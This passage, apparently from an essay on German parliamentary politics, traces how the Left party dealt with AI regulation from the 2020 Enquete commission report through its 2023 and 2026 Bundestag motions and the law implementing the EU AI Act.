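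Biadacz would have preferred the Left to vote yes or no rather than abstain. A clear vote is easier for the public to judge, but neither option fitted the Left's position well. Voting yes would have endorsed the report's economic focus, while voting no would have rejected the chapter on the state that Anke Domscheit-Berg's group had written. Biadacz also invited the Left to treat the report as a shared starting point. Left members teased him for dwelling on the abstention. Tatti told him that everyone had noticed it by now, and when he finished, Korte asked whether he could say more about it.

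The Left was less isolated on the substance than its abstention suggests. The SPD's speakers did not criticize the abstention, and members of the Left applauded René Röspel's call for stronger co-determination and Elvan Korkmaz-Emre's defence of data protection. Some also clapped when Danyal Bayaz of the Greens challenged Sitte's case by tying leadership in ethics to leadership in use.

### Reactions outside parliament

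Press coverage of the dissent was thin. Hoffmann quoted Sitte's reason for abstaining in *Jungle World*, but her article was about AI in journalism and gave the abstention a single paragraph. Hoffmann herself complained that none of the commission's project groups had developed concrete measures. That goes too far, since Brandenburg counted more than 230 proposals and some, such as the Social Innovation Fund, were quite specific. Her complaint was more justified for the media group, which suggested a possible digital tax without explaining how it would work. Sitte, by contrast, thought the report pointed in the wrong direction, which more detail would not have changed.

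Bitkom (2020), the digital industry's association, was much happier with the report and praised it as a reference work of lasting value on the day the commission handed it over. Much like Nadine Schön of CDU/CSU, Bitkom's president, Achim Berg, wanted to replace the principle of collecting as little data as possible. He also said that calls for separate AI regulation went completely in the wrong direction, and that high-risk uses should come under each sector's existing rules and authorities. This would rule out much of what Sitte demanded, but Berg's statement mentions neither the Left nor any special vote.

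### The motion of 2023

Sitte took up the report again in June 2023. By then the SPD, the Greens and the FDP governed together, and the EU's institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. In *Künstliche Intelligenz nachhaltig und sozial gerecht regulieren*, Sitte, Domscheit-Berg and colleagues (2023) asked the Bundestag to tell the government what to press for in those talks.

Their motion also used the Enquete report to criticise the government's own use of AI. The Left had asked the government two years in a row where it used AI, and Sitte and colleagues complained that the answers showed wide use without regard for the advice of the commission or of two other expert bodies. The Left had declined to approve the report, but its stated reason for abstaining was the economic focus.

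The motion was far more precise than Sitte's 2020 speech, which asked for binding standards without saying who would enforce them. She now wanted a public authority to check every high-risk system before it reached the market, and the government to give that authority enough money to do so.

Her old demand for access to algorithms also became clearer. People seriously affected by an automated decision would have a right to a human review, an understandable explanation and a look at the personal data behind the decision. They could also ask what would have had to be different for a better result. A family that lost its housing benefit might learn that a program had counted a recent change of address against it. A public register would list every AI system the federal government uses, and an independent body would review each one every year. Outsiders still could not test a program for bias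 themselves, so they would have less than full access.

The motion would also have banned emotion recognition everywhere, biometric identification (recognizing people by their faces or other bodily features) in public spaces, software that predicts crimes, and AI that assesses the performance or behaviour of schoolchildren. After the success of ChatGPT, the Left also wanted to treat all foundation models, the large general models that programs like ChatGPT run on, like high-risk systems. The motion includes nothing on autonomous weapons, and the AI Act does not cover military systems.

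On 8 November 2023 the committee on digital affairs recommended that the Bundestag reject the motion. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (2023) records that all five other groups voted against the Left. The legal committee voted the same way. Some of those present knew the argument well, including Ronja Kemmer, who had chaired the commission's group on the economy and spoke for CDU/CSU, and Christmann, who now represented the economics ministry.

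Sitte told the committee that the government defended the EU's single market very well, but fundamental rights, democracy and the environment less so. This was close to her complaint of 2020, although two of the three governing parties had then shared several of her views on regulation. Their replies, in the Bundestag's *Protokollauszug der 48. Sitzung* (2023), show that they still did:

- Parsa Marvi of the SPD supported the demands for understandable explanations, labels on AI-generated content and wider participation in setting technical standards. He thought it too early to choose a supervisory authority before the AI Act was finished.
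- Tabea Rößner of the Greens largely agreed about facial and emotion recognition and wanted a register for public administration too. She objected to classing all foundation models as high-risk.
- Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP called the motion the epitome of hostility to technology, and feared that nobody would develop foundation models in Europe any more.
- Barbara Benkstein of the AfD warned of costs that small companies and start-ups could not bear.

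Kemmer made two objections, the second stronger than the first. The Left wanted no differences in risk assessment within the high-risk category. She took this to mean that an application would always fall into the same class, wherever people used it, but the demand covered only systems already in the high-risk category. She also cited a project in southern Germany that used emotion recognition to help autistic children. The Left's ban allowed no exceptions, so it would have stopped this project along with police surveillance.

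Some of the motion's demands resemble the later AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions and requires labels on some AI-generated content. This resemblance is not evidence that the Left influenced the Act, because the European Parliament had settled its negotiating position six days before the date on the motion, and the German committee then rejected the motion.

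### The motions of 2026

By 2026 the CDU/CSU and the SPD were governing together again, and the FDP was no longer in the Bundestag. The Left filed two motions on AI that March. One of them, *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* (Lemke, Bünger and colleagues, 2026), called the AI Act a step in the right direction but far from enough. None of the Left politicians who had sat on the commission signed it, and it does not mention the 2020 report.

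Several of the motion's arguments are still familiar. Lemke and colleagues objected to public authorities using AI in discretionary decisions, for the same reason the Enquete commission did. They also wanted the government to assess the risk of all its AI systems and publish the results in a register. According to the motion, the government had classed all its chatbots as low-risk, although the AI Act required a higher class, and had left some systems unclassified.

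The old dispute over public money also returned. The Left opposed the government's plan to support a large AI data centre with 800 million euros, arguing that it would feed a speculative bubble at the environment's expense. The motion added subjects that Sitte's speech had barely covered, including payment for artists whose work companies use to train AI and decent conditions for the workers in poorer countries who label the data. It also called for a ban on AI that monitors and rates employees.

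Above all, the Left wanted to stop the EU from loosening the AI Act through the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments. The proposal would delay the rules for high-risk systems by a year and extend some exemptions to companies with up to 749 employees. Lemke and colleagues replied that a system's risk does not depend on the size of the company behind it. That is true of the harm to a rejected job applicant, but it does not resolve the concern that smaller firms find the paperwork harder to afford.

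On 10 June 2026 the committee on digital affairs recommended rejecting the motion. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026) lists the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the AfD in favour of rejection, and the Greens and the Left against. The Greens had changed sides since 2023. They still found the motion too focused on risks, but considered the dangers real.

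The second motion concerned biometric recognition. In 2023 Sitte had warned that the government would let facial recognition in "through the back door" by allowing the police to search recordings afterwards. The final AI Act bans real-time identification, with wide exceptions, and is more permissive about later searches. The Left now wanted Germany to use its right to pass stricter rules and ban both in public spaces. It argued that the systems often pick out the wrong person and make more mistakes with Black people.

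The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht* (2026) on biometric recognition shows that the CDU/CSU and the SPD voted to reject this motion too, while the Greens and the Left supported it. The AfD said it would reject the motion because the police might need such tools, but it abstained in the vote.

The SPD rejected both motions, saying that the government's bill to implement the AI Act already met their central aims. This is hard to accept for the biometric motion, because the bill mainly settled which authorities would supervise AI in Germany, and the Greens were still asking for a biometric ban in the same meeting. The bill did not provide the public register either. The coalition added a register of certain high-risk systems, but closed it to the public.

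The Left abstained on that bill in the committee, this time giving a specific legal reason. It welcomed the new supervisory structure as overdue, but the leadership of the Federal Network Agency, the main supervisor, would also staff the chamber meant to oversee the most sensitive uses independently. The party doubted that this met the AI Act's requirements, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht* (2026) on the bill. The Greens also thought the supervision insufficiently independent and voted no. In the labour committee, the Left voted no as well.

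The Left did vote for the amendments proposed by the coalition parties, CDU/CSU and the SPD. These require the government to evaluate the new structure and, after three years at the latest, to take the views of consumer and civil society groups into account. The Left said that these groups and the people affected had to take part in the evaluation, much as Sitte had said about the public in 2020. The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June, according to the Bundesrat's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), and the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published it on 28 July.
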